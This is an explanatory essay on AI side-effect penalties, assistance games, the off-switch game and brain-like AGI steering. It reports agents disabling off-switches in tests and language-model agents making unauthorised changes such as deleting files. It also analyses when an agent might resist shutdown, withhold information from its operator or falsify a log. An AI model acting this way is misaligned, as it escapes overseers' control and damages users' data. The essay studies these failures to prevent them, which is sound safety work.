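"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" (2020) derives its penalty from one reason to care about side effects: people may later want something else done in the same environment. The agent earns extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, each defined as reaching some goal state. On its own, this reward makes the agent take food away from people, to keep tasks involving the food possible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far, and give credit for a future task only to the extent that both agents could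 complete it. When each action has only one possible outcome, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

Estimating the values instead of tabulating them made the method more practical. A small network learned to predict how easily the agent could reach a given goal from a given state, and the agent used a sample of ten future tasks. In a puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but the agent with the network averaged 1.04 side effects per game, compared with 3 for an agent without a penalty. In three easier environments, the exact method avoided every side effect, and the network version averaged between 0.12 and 0.53.

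Attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't need a list of states at all. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of n auxiliary reward functions and have it learn a Q-function for each. The agent then pays for changing how well it could pursue these other goals. In the averaged form that Turner used a year later, the reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |, summed over i = 1 to n

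where ∅ means doing nothing for one step and λ is the weight. Suppose the file agent's task reward counts only tidiness. Its first auxiliary goal is to restore old documents on request and its second is to keep the archive small. With λ = 1, its options compare as follows.

| Action | Task reward | Q for restoring documents | Q for a small archive | Mean change | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
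| Do nothing | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Archive | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 |

The penalty makes the agent archive the folder instead of deleting it. This holds for any penalty weight between ⅓ and 5, and above 5 the agent does nothing. The agent's estimates don't have to be exact either. The correct first Q-value after a deletion is 2, but with a weight of 1 the agent would still archive if it overestimated that value, as long as its estimate stayed below 4. Utility indifference has no such margin for error when the agent loses almost nothing by interfering with the button.

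One of these auxiliary goals comes close to specifying the harm, but the method doesn't depend on that. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in the gridworld with the box. Their explanation is that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. For instance, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases.

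AUP penalises gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. The penalty on gains discourages the agent from avoiding an expected shutdown, because staying on would make it better able to pursue almost any goal. In a test with an off-switch, a version that penalised only losses disabled the switch.

The version of AUP without a world model also failed this test. A Q-value assumes that the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal from the next step on, so the agent could still disable the switch after one step of doing nothing. In the 2019 paper's illustration, disabling the switch at once therefore brings a penalty of 1. A comparison with being shut down would have brought a penalty of 250 at the discount factor used in the experiments. The full version of AUP, which simulated nine steps with a perfect model, passed this test and the four others. Dropping the world model makes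 AUP's requirements much easier to meet, but weakens it against delayed effects, including getting around a shutdown.

### The SafeLife experiments

*SafeLife* is a video game for testing whether agents avoid side effects. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, warned that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tried AUP on four *SafeLife* tasks.

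The agent sees a window of 25 × 25 cells and earns points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Its reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. At the end of each game, the researchers compared the green cells with the arrangement that would have evolved without the agent.

The researchers derived the auxiliary goal from images of the game instead of choosing it by hand. The agent collected these images by moving at random for the first 100,000 steps. The researchers then used them to train an autoencoder, a network that compressed each image to a single number and tried to reconstruct the image from it. That number was the only auxiliary reward. They trained a second network for a million steps to learn the Q-values for this reward, then trained the agent with the AUP penalty. The table compares the result with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

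| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | 75% |

A cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, often prevented more side effects in the three static tasks but reduced the agent's reward. In the task with yellow cells, where the world changes by itself, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

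These results have limits. In the main comparison, the researchers tested agents on the levels used for training. Raising the weight far enough made the agent stop moving. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one worked worse, which surprised Turner and colleagues because the opposite had happened in the gridworlds.

Even so, SafeLife shows that some impact measures don't need an inspectable world model. The auxiliary reward was one number from a learned encoder, and nobody could tell from it which patterns were fragile or what would happen to them. Like DreamerV3's reward predictor, the encoder and the Q-network were used only during training, so they don't control what the finished agent does. This form of AUP needs value estimates that the training program can query and a training reward that developers can edit. Developers of language models already control the training reward,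 but this method would only teach a model a habit of caution, which may fail in unfamiliar situations, just as trained obedience to a shutdown command may.

### Side effects of language-model agents

When *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) drew attention to side effects, practical systems were far from having a world model rich enough to avoid them in general. Language models now encode a great deal of information about offices and computers, but tests from 2026 show that they still often do more than they are asked to.

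*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 ordinary tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. A program recorded every change W that the agent made and removed the set A of changes that the user had authorised. Whatever remained counted as collateral damage:

CD = W \ A

In 15.2% of runs, the agent made at least one unauthorised change, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel one. The rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but this figure includes ambiguous requests, for which the benchmark sets no goal and counts any change as a violation. On unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%. The agents did worst on ambiguous requests, acting on 38.8% of them without asking a question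 first, although they had been instructed to ask.

Coding agents behave similarly. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case very close to the file agent's, in which four agents received the same request to tidy up and three destroyed a file called .env.old. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks while appearing to complete them.

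These benchmarks use a written boundary for each task, rather than an impact measure, to specify what the agent may change. Impact measures were supposed to avoid the work of writing these boundaries. A boundary can also permit a disastrous change or forbid a trivial one. But it captures what the agent has permission to do, which a distance from a baseline cannot. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) notes that a user may want an agent to delete the temporary files it generated, but that deleting unrelated files from the same folder is excessive. Both deletions might change the agent's future options by the same amount.

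### Supplying the penalty

The most direct way to get a penalty from a language model is to ask it what an action would change compared with doing nothing. Its answers may be poor, because models seem to have trouble recognising side effects even after the fact. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), models reviewed records of computer tasks and classified the mistakes. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 77.7% of critical mistakes but only 24.1% of bad side effects, and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 75.8% and 12.1% correctly. A model may have noticed a side effect but filed it under another kind of mistake, so these figures don't measure how often it saw nothing wrong. They suggest that a general request to look for problems won't reliably separate side effects from other failures.

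A developer could instead train value heads, small networks that use the language model's activations to estimate how well someone could still pursue a given auxiliary goal. For the file agent, one head might predict whether the company could still produce last year's accounts. This would copy the SafeLife design most closely, but each head would need many examples of actions and their later consequences. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, loosen this requirement by replacing AUP's Q-values with any scoring functions, including the judgments of smaller models, and adjusting the penalty's weight as losses occur. Their penalty helps select among candidate actions when the agent acts, so correcting a score can change behaviour without retraining the agent.

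Estimates of reversibility may be easier to get, since much of the information is in the tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies each action by whether and how it can be undone, which gives a ratio for the whole task before the agent starts. *POLAR* (2026) derives a graded score from written relations between actions and objects, and produces a sequence of recovery steps that people can inspect before approving the action. Neither method requires finding anything in the model's weights. But measuring reversibility alone leads to the omelette problem, because sending a requested report is as irreversible as sending it to the wrong person.

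Another candidate is empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates it from records of what agents did, without reference to their goals. Such estimates may help monitor an agent's influence, but empowerment makes a poor penalty for side effects. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an agent that destroys one option and creates another may have as much empowerment as before.

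### What the description leaves out

An impact measure can detect a change only if the change affects the measure's inputs. Critics can therefore object that the designers still have to know what matters, and merely specify it in the state description instead of the reward.

AUP partly answers this objection. The researchers gave the SafeLife encoder no information about the value of green cells, and the penalty still protected many of them. The inputs don't have to identify the harm, as long as they include something that changes with it. But the green cells were visible in the encoder's training images. Suppose the file agent's first auxiliary goal depends only on whether a document with the right title exists, and the supposed duplicates have the same titles but different contents. Deleting the folder then leaves the Q-values at 6 and 7, so the mean change is 0. Deletion scores 3 and archiving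 scores 2, so the agent deletes the folder.

Hidden effects of this kind occur in real software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) set eleven tasks in which a routine command also did damage that the user couldn't see from the command, such as deleting source files. None of the agents tested reliably prevented the damage on an ordinary filesystem. Asking the user for permission did not solve the problem, because the user saw only the command, not its effects.

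The researchers then used a filesystem that holds back changes until somebody reviews them and shows the agent what has changed. In one case, Claude saw that a formatting command had deleted two documents, undid the command, read the script and recognised it as destructive. For files, a real comparison of before and after can replace a predicted one, so no world model is necessary. In other cases, the agent saw the damage but accepted it as part of the task. A complete description of the changes therefore didn't guarantee a correct judgment, although the user could still reject them.

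A list of changed files, like a command's output, also doesn't show whether the finance team will need the folder next month. A language model may be able to infer this if its inputs include the team's emails, while the SafeLife encoder could not make such an inference from its images. Without the emails, neither the model's answers nor a penalty based on them will reflect the loss.

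## What do assistance games need?

Impact measures keep a flawed reward function and limit the damage it can do. In an assistance game, the agent instead tries to satisfy a person's reward function, which it doesn't know and must infer from what the person does and says. If the file agent is unsure whether its operator wants a folder deleted, it has a reason to ask first and to let the operator stop it.

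### A reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for a person H and a robot R who act in the same world. At each step, both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two actions, and θ stands for whatever determines what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values, and revises this belief b after each of the person's actions:

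b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ)

The last factor is a model of human behaviour, which gives the probability that a person with wishes θ would take that action. Suppose the file agent thinks its operator is equally likely to mainly want free space or mainly want to keep records, and the operator then archives a folder by hand. If the agent expects someone who wants space to do this 20% of the time and someone who wants records to do it 80% of the time, the probability it assigns to the operator wanting records rises from 50% to 80%.

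Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about the human's reward function. The game therefore needs four parts: that belief, a model of human behaviour, a world model that predicts the next state, and a planner that picks actions by their expected reward under the belief. Designers have to specify a set of candidate reward functions that includes the correct one, but they don't have to identify which one it is.

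The model of human behaviour matters because the same action can mean different things. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies, after which the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. With θ = 0.51, a person working alone would make two paperclips. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, the robot would learn only that θ is above 0.5, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 but signals that the two are worth about the same. A robot that interprets the choice this way makes 50 of each, worth 50. People who know that a machine is learning from them have reason to teach it like this, and a machine that models them as acting alone can misinterpret what they do.

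Finding the best strategies exactly takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be rational, but its method still needs a model of how the person behaves.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to shutdown. The robot has a possible action worth U to a person, and only the person knows U. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

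Suppose the file agent believes that deleting a folder is worth +40 to its operator with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. Deleting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0. A rational operator allows the deletion only if it is good, so asking is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. If the operator gives the wrong answer one time in five, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 40 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 60 = 14.4, which is still better than the 0 expected from deleting at once or switching off.

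In general, the agent's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max( E[U], 0 )

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. If the person is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. Utility indifference needs a compensating term to stop the agent from resisting a halt. Here the agent prefers to leave the switch alone, because a halt tells it that the action was bad. This depends on connecting the operator's decision to the operator's wishes. If the agent thought halts came at random, it would never strictly prefer to wait.

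The table shows how the incentive changes as the agent becomes more confident that deletion is worth +40.

| Probability of +40 | Delete at once | Ask a rational operator | Ask an operator who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 24 | 14.4 |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 27.6 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 32 |

With the fallible operator, the agent asks as long as the probability it assigns to +40 is between about 27% and 86%. Its belief doesn't need to be exact, but overconfidence removes the protection that asking provides. If the true probability is 60% and the agent is wrongly certain of +40, it expects 40 from acting and 32 from asking, so it deletes the folder without asking.

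For a belief about U that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

π′ measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's judgment, which grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second is what the agent would lose if the person's interventions had nothing to do with U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

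Designers could make the agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also assumes that the agent can learn about U only from the person's decision. If the file agent could learn about U by reading the finance team's emails, it might do better to disable the switch, read them and then decide for itself.

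### Errors the agent cannot learn away

Carey tested what happens when the mistake is in the candidate reward functions. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign, and the agent calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This gives 2 or 54, so the agent prefers the risky action whatever the person tells it about θ. If θ is 1, the person loses 50. The sign error and this value of θ occur together 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. The person can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so the expected result is negative however well the person instructs the agent.

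Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent uses the same faulty formula to decide whether to obey. Hard-coding obedience helps, and the person can then achieve an expected reward of 0.9. But an agent with the faulty formula will avoid situations in which the switch works, if it can, because it expects being halted to reduce its reward.

One precaution is to check the agent's model before trusting it. Carey considers an agent that follows instructions for a trial period and then acts independently only if its model would have predicted those instructions. This check fails if the agent confuses two actions. Suppose the file agent records archiving and deleting as the same action, "clear the folder". It watches its operator archive a hundred folders and predicts "clear" correctly every time, so it passes the trial and then starts deleting folders instead of archiving them.

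The calculation in the off-switch game is correct, but it assumes a correct prior and correct candidate rewards. Operators need an off switch most when some part of the design has failed, and that part may be one of these assumptions. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the agent's beliefs are wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module, and ensuring this raises the same difficulties as utility indifference.

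### When the agent knows more than the person

Even an agent with a correct belief may not defer to the person if the two have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with another agent that deletes files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the agent knows which version its deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

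| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average of 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. The agent therefore serves the person better by sometimes not asking, even though the person is perfectly rational.

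Garber and colleagues proved that the agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can communicate everything it has observed. But giving the person more information, or letting the agent send short messages, sometimes makes it optimal for the agent to defer less often. The file agent may have read thousands of documents before sending a one-line request, so its operator will rarely be fully informed. An operator who later finds that the agent acted without asking could not easily tell whether it had useful private information or a reversed sign.

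An agent may also have reasons to control what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) identifies three. One is to pass on information. If the agent knows which versions of a program are compatible with the person's computer, it can hide the others from a list so that the person chooses correctly. Another is to learn about preferences, by making two similar options look different and watching which one the person picks. The paper proves that free two-way communication can remove both of these reasons if each side understands the other.

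The third reason is human error. Suppose a person must choose between two settings. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. People in this model make more mistakes when the difference in value is small. If they read the exact values in a manual, their expected reward is 3.86. If they read a short summary that identifies only the better setting, they treat that setting as worth its average, 4, and their expected reward rises to 3.93, so the agent does better to withhold the manual. Whether this helps depends on whether the model of human error is right, because an agent that underestimates its operator will withhold information the operator could have used.

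### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds, with about ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the block-building video game Minecraft. A simulated person sees the plan of a house and starts building. The assistant sees the person's actions but not the plan, and must work out what to build. The grid measures 11 × 10 × 10 and allows more than 10^400 plans. The shared reward is +1 for an action that brings the structure closer to the plan and −1 for one that takes it further away.

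An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, built almost nothing. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to avoid placing blocks. Even the best PPO variant completed 7% of the house. That variant earned reward only for its own actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself.

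AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. One network takes the history of the game as input and produces four outputs: suggested actions for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the person's next action, and a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house. A tree search uses these outputs to compare possible actions, and its choices become training examples for the network. This assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

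To model human behaviour realistically, the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. After three minutes, simulated people who only maximised reward had finished about 80% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. The best simulation combined imitation of the recordings with planning. The table compares assistants that worked with this simulated person.

| Assistant | Share of house built by the assistant | Actions by the simulated person |
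|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict people's building actions | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Human participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. When a participant removed a misplaced block, AssistanceZero often inferred the mistake and removed others like it.

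The researchers also turned off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, and performance did not fall. The assistant can therefore amortise both belief updating and planning, which makes assistance games more compatible with pretrained models than their formal definition suggests. But with the search off, the goal prediction no longer affects the assistant's actions, so correcting it would not change what the assistant does. The same is true of DreamerV3's reward predictor after training.

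Training also required knowing the goals. The researchers drew every house from a dataset, so they could train the network on the correct plan and calculate the reward for each block. They tested it on new houses, but these came from the same dataset. To train the file agent this way, they would need many companies' complete wishes for their shared drives and a program that could score any result against those wishes.

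Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a version for language models in which developers would collect written task descriptions, one language model would play a person who wants a task done, and another would judge whether the assistant succeeded. The assistant would see only the conversation, so it would have a reason to ask questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a related game, in which θ is an ordinary-language description of the user's intent and the agent plans against a fixed model of the user. These designs replace the exact reward with a judgment about whether the result fits a description, so errors in that judgment become errors in the reward.

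### Can a pretrained model hold the belief?

Ordinary training on human feedback doesn't require a belief of this kind. Emmons and colleagues describe its result as a policy that maximises a single estimate of the reward, fitted to people's comparisons. For the file agent's folder, the estimate would be 0, the average of the two possibilities. A folder whose deletion is certain to be worth 0 would get the same estimate, even though asking about it gains nothing and asking about the uncertain folder is worth 24. A single number is enough to choose among actions when the agent can learn nothing more, but the agent can't use it to tell when a question is worthwhile. Laidlaw and colleagues add that rating answers one at a time discourages questions, since a question rarely looks like the most helpful answer.

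The language model might still infer what a particular user wants from the conversation, whatever the reward model leaves out. One way to use this ability is to keep beliefs about the user's goals in a separate program. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did this with CLIPS, described in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024). CLIPS holds an explicit probability for each possible goal. It uses a planner to judge how well the person's actions fit each goal, and a language model to estimate the probability that someone with that goal would say what the person said.

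If the file agent's operator says "clear out the old stuff", the language model might assign a 2% probability to someone saying this if they want to free up space, and 0.5% if they want to keep records. If the two goals were equally likely before, the first now has a probability of 80%. Anyone can read or correct that number, and the planner will use the correction. In tasks in a gridworld and a simulated home, CLIPS identified goals much more accurately than GPT-4V did alone. However, its designers had to supply the possible goals and a model of each environment, which is far harder for an office than for a gridworld.

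Other researchers have tried to train the language model itself to update its beliefs correctly. Linlu Qiu and colleagues used a flight-booking task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and then sees which one the user prefers. The user weighs four features, such as price and departure time, and each weight has five possible values. A short program can calculate the ideal belief about these weights and the best recommendation. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a model to imitate this program's recommendations, including its early mistakes, and another to recommend the flight the user actually prefers.

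*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the models' internals as well as their answers. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2 9B, a small model from 2024, agreed with the ideal program in the final round about one time in three, roughly the rate expected by chance. The copy trained on true choices agreed 69% of the time, and the copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed 84% of the time. So the model learned more about uncertainty from imitating the program's well-reasoned guesses than from being trained on the right answers.

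Linear probes recovered beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained copies. To test whether the copies used these beliefs, the researchers replaced part of the activations with a pattern typical of a particular preference. They then scored how often the recommendation correctly changed or stayed the same, where chance is 50%. The copy trained on the program's recommendations scored 77%, and the copy trained on true choices scored 52%. The second copy therefore encoded a belief that mostly did not affect its choices. When the researchers fed its decoded belief into the explicit utility formula, accuracy rose from 69% to 78%. The same procedure improved the first copy's accuracy by only two percentage points.

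This is good evidence that a pretrained model can learn a belief that at least partly governs its behaviour. The evidence that engineers could edit such a belief precisely is weaker, because changing the activations at a single word and layer had no effect, and the researchers had to change eight layers across 33 word fragments. In the upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but changing it no longer affected the answer. The task also has a short list of possible preferences and a user who always picks the best flight. Trainers needed to know both to produce ideal recommendations, and they know neither for the file agent's operator. Larger current models may do better without special training, but these experiments don't test them.

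Developers could also train an agent to defer without giving it any belief about θ. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses between acting and asking, and its choice depends on learned rewards instead of uncertainty about what the person wants. This is easier to apply to a language model, because trainers only need to score its decisions about when to ask. But like trained obedience to a shutdown command, this habit may fail in new situations, because the agent won't automatically value asking more when it is more uncertain.

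### Values that are not a reward function

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person acts at least roughly according to a utility function, even if nobody can write it down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) rejects this assumption. It argues that some human values have no common scale, so people's preferences can be incomplete, and that preferences leave out much of what the values behind them mean. It proposes instead to align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people the system affects could agree on.

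Suppose the operator must decide whether to keep old letters from customers. Deleting them protects the customers' privacy, and keeping them preserves a record of what the company promised. The operator may be unable to rank these options, even if deleting the letters would save a little money on storage. But if every θ the agent considers gives both options a number, the agent can only interpret the operator's hesitation as a near tie. It may then delete the letters because of the small saving.

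Defenders can reply that the framework is more flexible than this. Laidlaw and colleagues allow θ to be any information that defines the shared goal, such as the tests that a program should pass, and not just a list of weights. A written description could include the standards of a role. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also lets θ change, allowing a different preference in every round. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extend the off-switch game to people who cannot compare some of their options. They find that an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility, which supports the original argument.

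The reply works well for a house in Minecraft, where the plan contains everything the assistant needs to know about the goal, but it is weaker for the letters. The file agent decided to ask about the folder because 24 is more than 0, and that calculation needs a common scale for good and bad outcomes. If privacy and record-keeping share no such scale, asking has no single expected value. The agent could still follow a rule to ask whenever its operator might find the options incomparable, but designers would have to supply that rule, because maximising expected reward would not produce it.

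## What does steering a brain-like AI need?

Steven Byrnes studies what he calls brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence that learns and plans with the same basic algorithms as the human brain. Nobody has built one or fully understands those algorithms. Byrnes expects such a system to use reinforcement learning, with a learned world model and a learned value function that guides its planning, so it would have several of the separate parts that language models lack. Its programmers would have to write the reward function themselves, whereas the agent in an assistance game has to infer a person's reward function.

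### Two subsystems

Byrnes describes the architecture in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. According to its third post, *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), a learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its early outputs are useless, and it acquires its world model and value estimates from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies. For instance, it causes goosebumps in the cold and rewards the learning subsystem when a hungry person eats. A squirrel and a person may have similar learning algorithms but learn different things, because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts.

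Suppose engineers built the file agent this way, with one innate drive for tidiness and another against complaints (the numbers are again invented). A thought generator in the learning subsystem proposes a thought, such as deleting the folder of duplicates. Learned predictors called thought assessors then estimate what each drive will register if the agent goes ahead. If they predict 10 points of tidiness and a 2% chance of a complaint, the steering subsystem combines these by a fixed formula into a single number, the thought's valence:

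valence = tidiness − 50 × P(complaint) = 10 − 50 × 0.02 = 9

Archiving would bring 8 points of tidiness and no complaint, so its valence is 8 and the agent deletes the folder. A colleague then complains. The steering subsystem detects the complaint with its own circuits and corrects the assessor:

P ← P + α · (outcome − P)

The outcome is 1 if there was a complaint and 0 otherwise. After a complaint, with a learning rate α of 0.1, the predicted chance of a complaint rises from 2% to 11.8%. The valence of deleting a similar folder falls to 4.1, so next time the agent archives the folder instead. Byrnes thinks the brain's actual rule resembles temporal-difference learning, which corrects earlier predictions using later ones as well as outcomes.

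The assessors, unlike DreamerV3's reward predictor, still affect every choice after training, so editing one changes behaviour at once. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes warns that corrections come too late for some plans, such as one where the agent rewrites its own reward function. The file agent likewise learned from the complaint only after deleting the folder.

This division of the brain is a hypothesis. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes writes that connectionist neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly would probably accept most of it. He expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. His evidence includes the size of the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the learning cortex and striatum. It takes up 87% of the brain in humans, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures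 connect learning with intelligence, but they don't show that the cortex lacks innate concepts. The Asterisk magazine essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses the framework and predicts that studying how the steering system teaches the learner will produce important alignment ideas. Engineers could build an AI with this structure even if the brain works differently, so a mistake about the brain would mainly hurt proposals that copy human instincts.

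### Pointing at a learned concept

The steering subsystem has no access to what the learning subsystem has learned. Byrnes illustrates this with a mouse that runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome can't specify which neurons will do so, so it can't connect them to the escape response. The mouse instead has a second, cruder visual system in its brainstem, with a fixed detector for these shapes.

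Programmers of a brain-like AGI would face the same problem. Their code could count duplicate files or check whether a message came through a complaints form, but it couldn't refer to the finance team's welfare, because that concept would be an unlabelled pattern in a world model that didn't exist when they wrote the code.

The human brain may get around this with simple built-in detectors that direct later learning. Newborns, for example, seem to have brainstem circuits that draw their attention to faces and speech. Designers could copy this approach, but they would have to work out how a detector for voices could lead to concern for the people speaking.

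Another approach is to train an assessor on human labels. Byrnes once suggested having people mark the moments in videos that show human flourishing, then rewarding the AGI whenever its thoughts activate an assessor trained on those labels. He called this a lousy method with some chance of working. A reader objected that nobody could tell whether the assessor was generalising wrongly as the AGI became more capable, and Byrnes agreed.

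Designers might also fix the form of the world model in advance, for instance by requiring it to describe objects in three-dimensional space. Their code could then refer to those objects directly. Byrnes doubts that this would cover concepts such as honesty or the efficiency of a solar cell. A supporter of the idea replied that code could define efficiency by how much power a panel would produce in standard sunlight, but conceded that honesty might have no precise definition.

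### Designing social instincts

One of Byrnes's two main plans is to give the AGI something like human social instincts, such as compassion and a wish to follow norms. This plan requires designers to write a reward function in the source code, but not to find or read anything in the learned world model. Byrnes thinks the genome builds these instincts with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code, but nobody knows what those lines are. He doesn't expect an AGI to develop social instincts by itself, because high-functioning sociopaths lack some of them and are still intelligent.

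The obvious reward functions score what the agent visibly does. Byrnes calls them behaviourist and thinks they teach an agent to avoid getting caught. If the file agent loses reward whenever a log shows that it deleted a needed file, it can avoid the loss by keeping the file or by falsifying the log. He believes human compassion depends on a different kind of reward, which responds partly to what a person is thinking. A reward like this could penalise a plan to falsify the log while the agent was still considering it. But the steering subsystem would then need to detect what a thought is about, which is the same problem as pointing at a learned concept.

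The plan is appealing because some people with human instincts turn out wise and kind. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes says his biggest concern is that these instincts may work well only in agents that think at human speed and live in a human society where no one has overwhelming power. An AGI might meet none of these conditions. In December 2025 he called for a new field of reward function design, because researchers have long studied how agents learn from rewards but have no established theory of which rewards would make a powerful agent care about people.

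### Editing what the agent values

Byrnes's other plan edits the value function directly. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), he compares it to what happens when someone hears a person they idolise praise the moon. They may start to like everything connected with the moon, from trading cards to the idea of becoming an astronaut, and they would oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. In his simplified model, a thought is made up of concepts, and its valence is a weighted sum of theirs:

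V(thought) = Σ a_i · v_i, summed over concepts i

Here a_i is how strongly the thought involves concept i, and v_i is that concept's valence. Designers would let the AGI learn about the world, then find the activity that represents a concept such as "human flourishing" and give it a very high valence. They might also set all other valences to zero.

Suppose that, for the file agent, restoring a folder involves the concept "helping colleagues" at 0.6 and "tidy drive" at 0.1, while deleting it involves helping at 0.1 and tidiness at 0.8. With valences of 2 for helping and 10 for tidiness, restoring scores 2.2 and deleting scores 8.2. Raising the valence of helping above 14 reverses the choice, so the edit leaves far more room for numerical error than utility indifference does.

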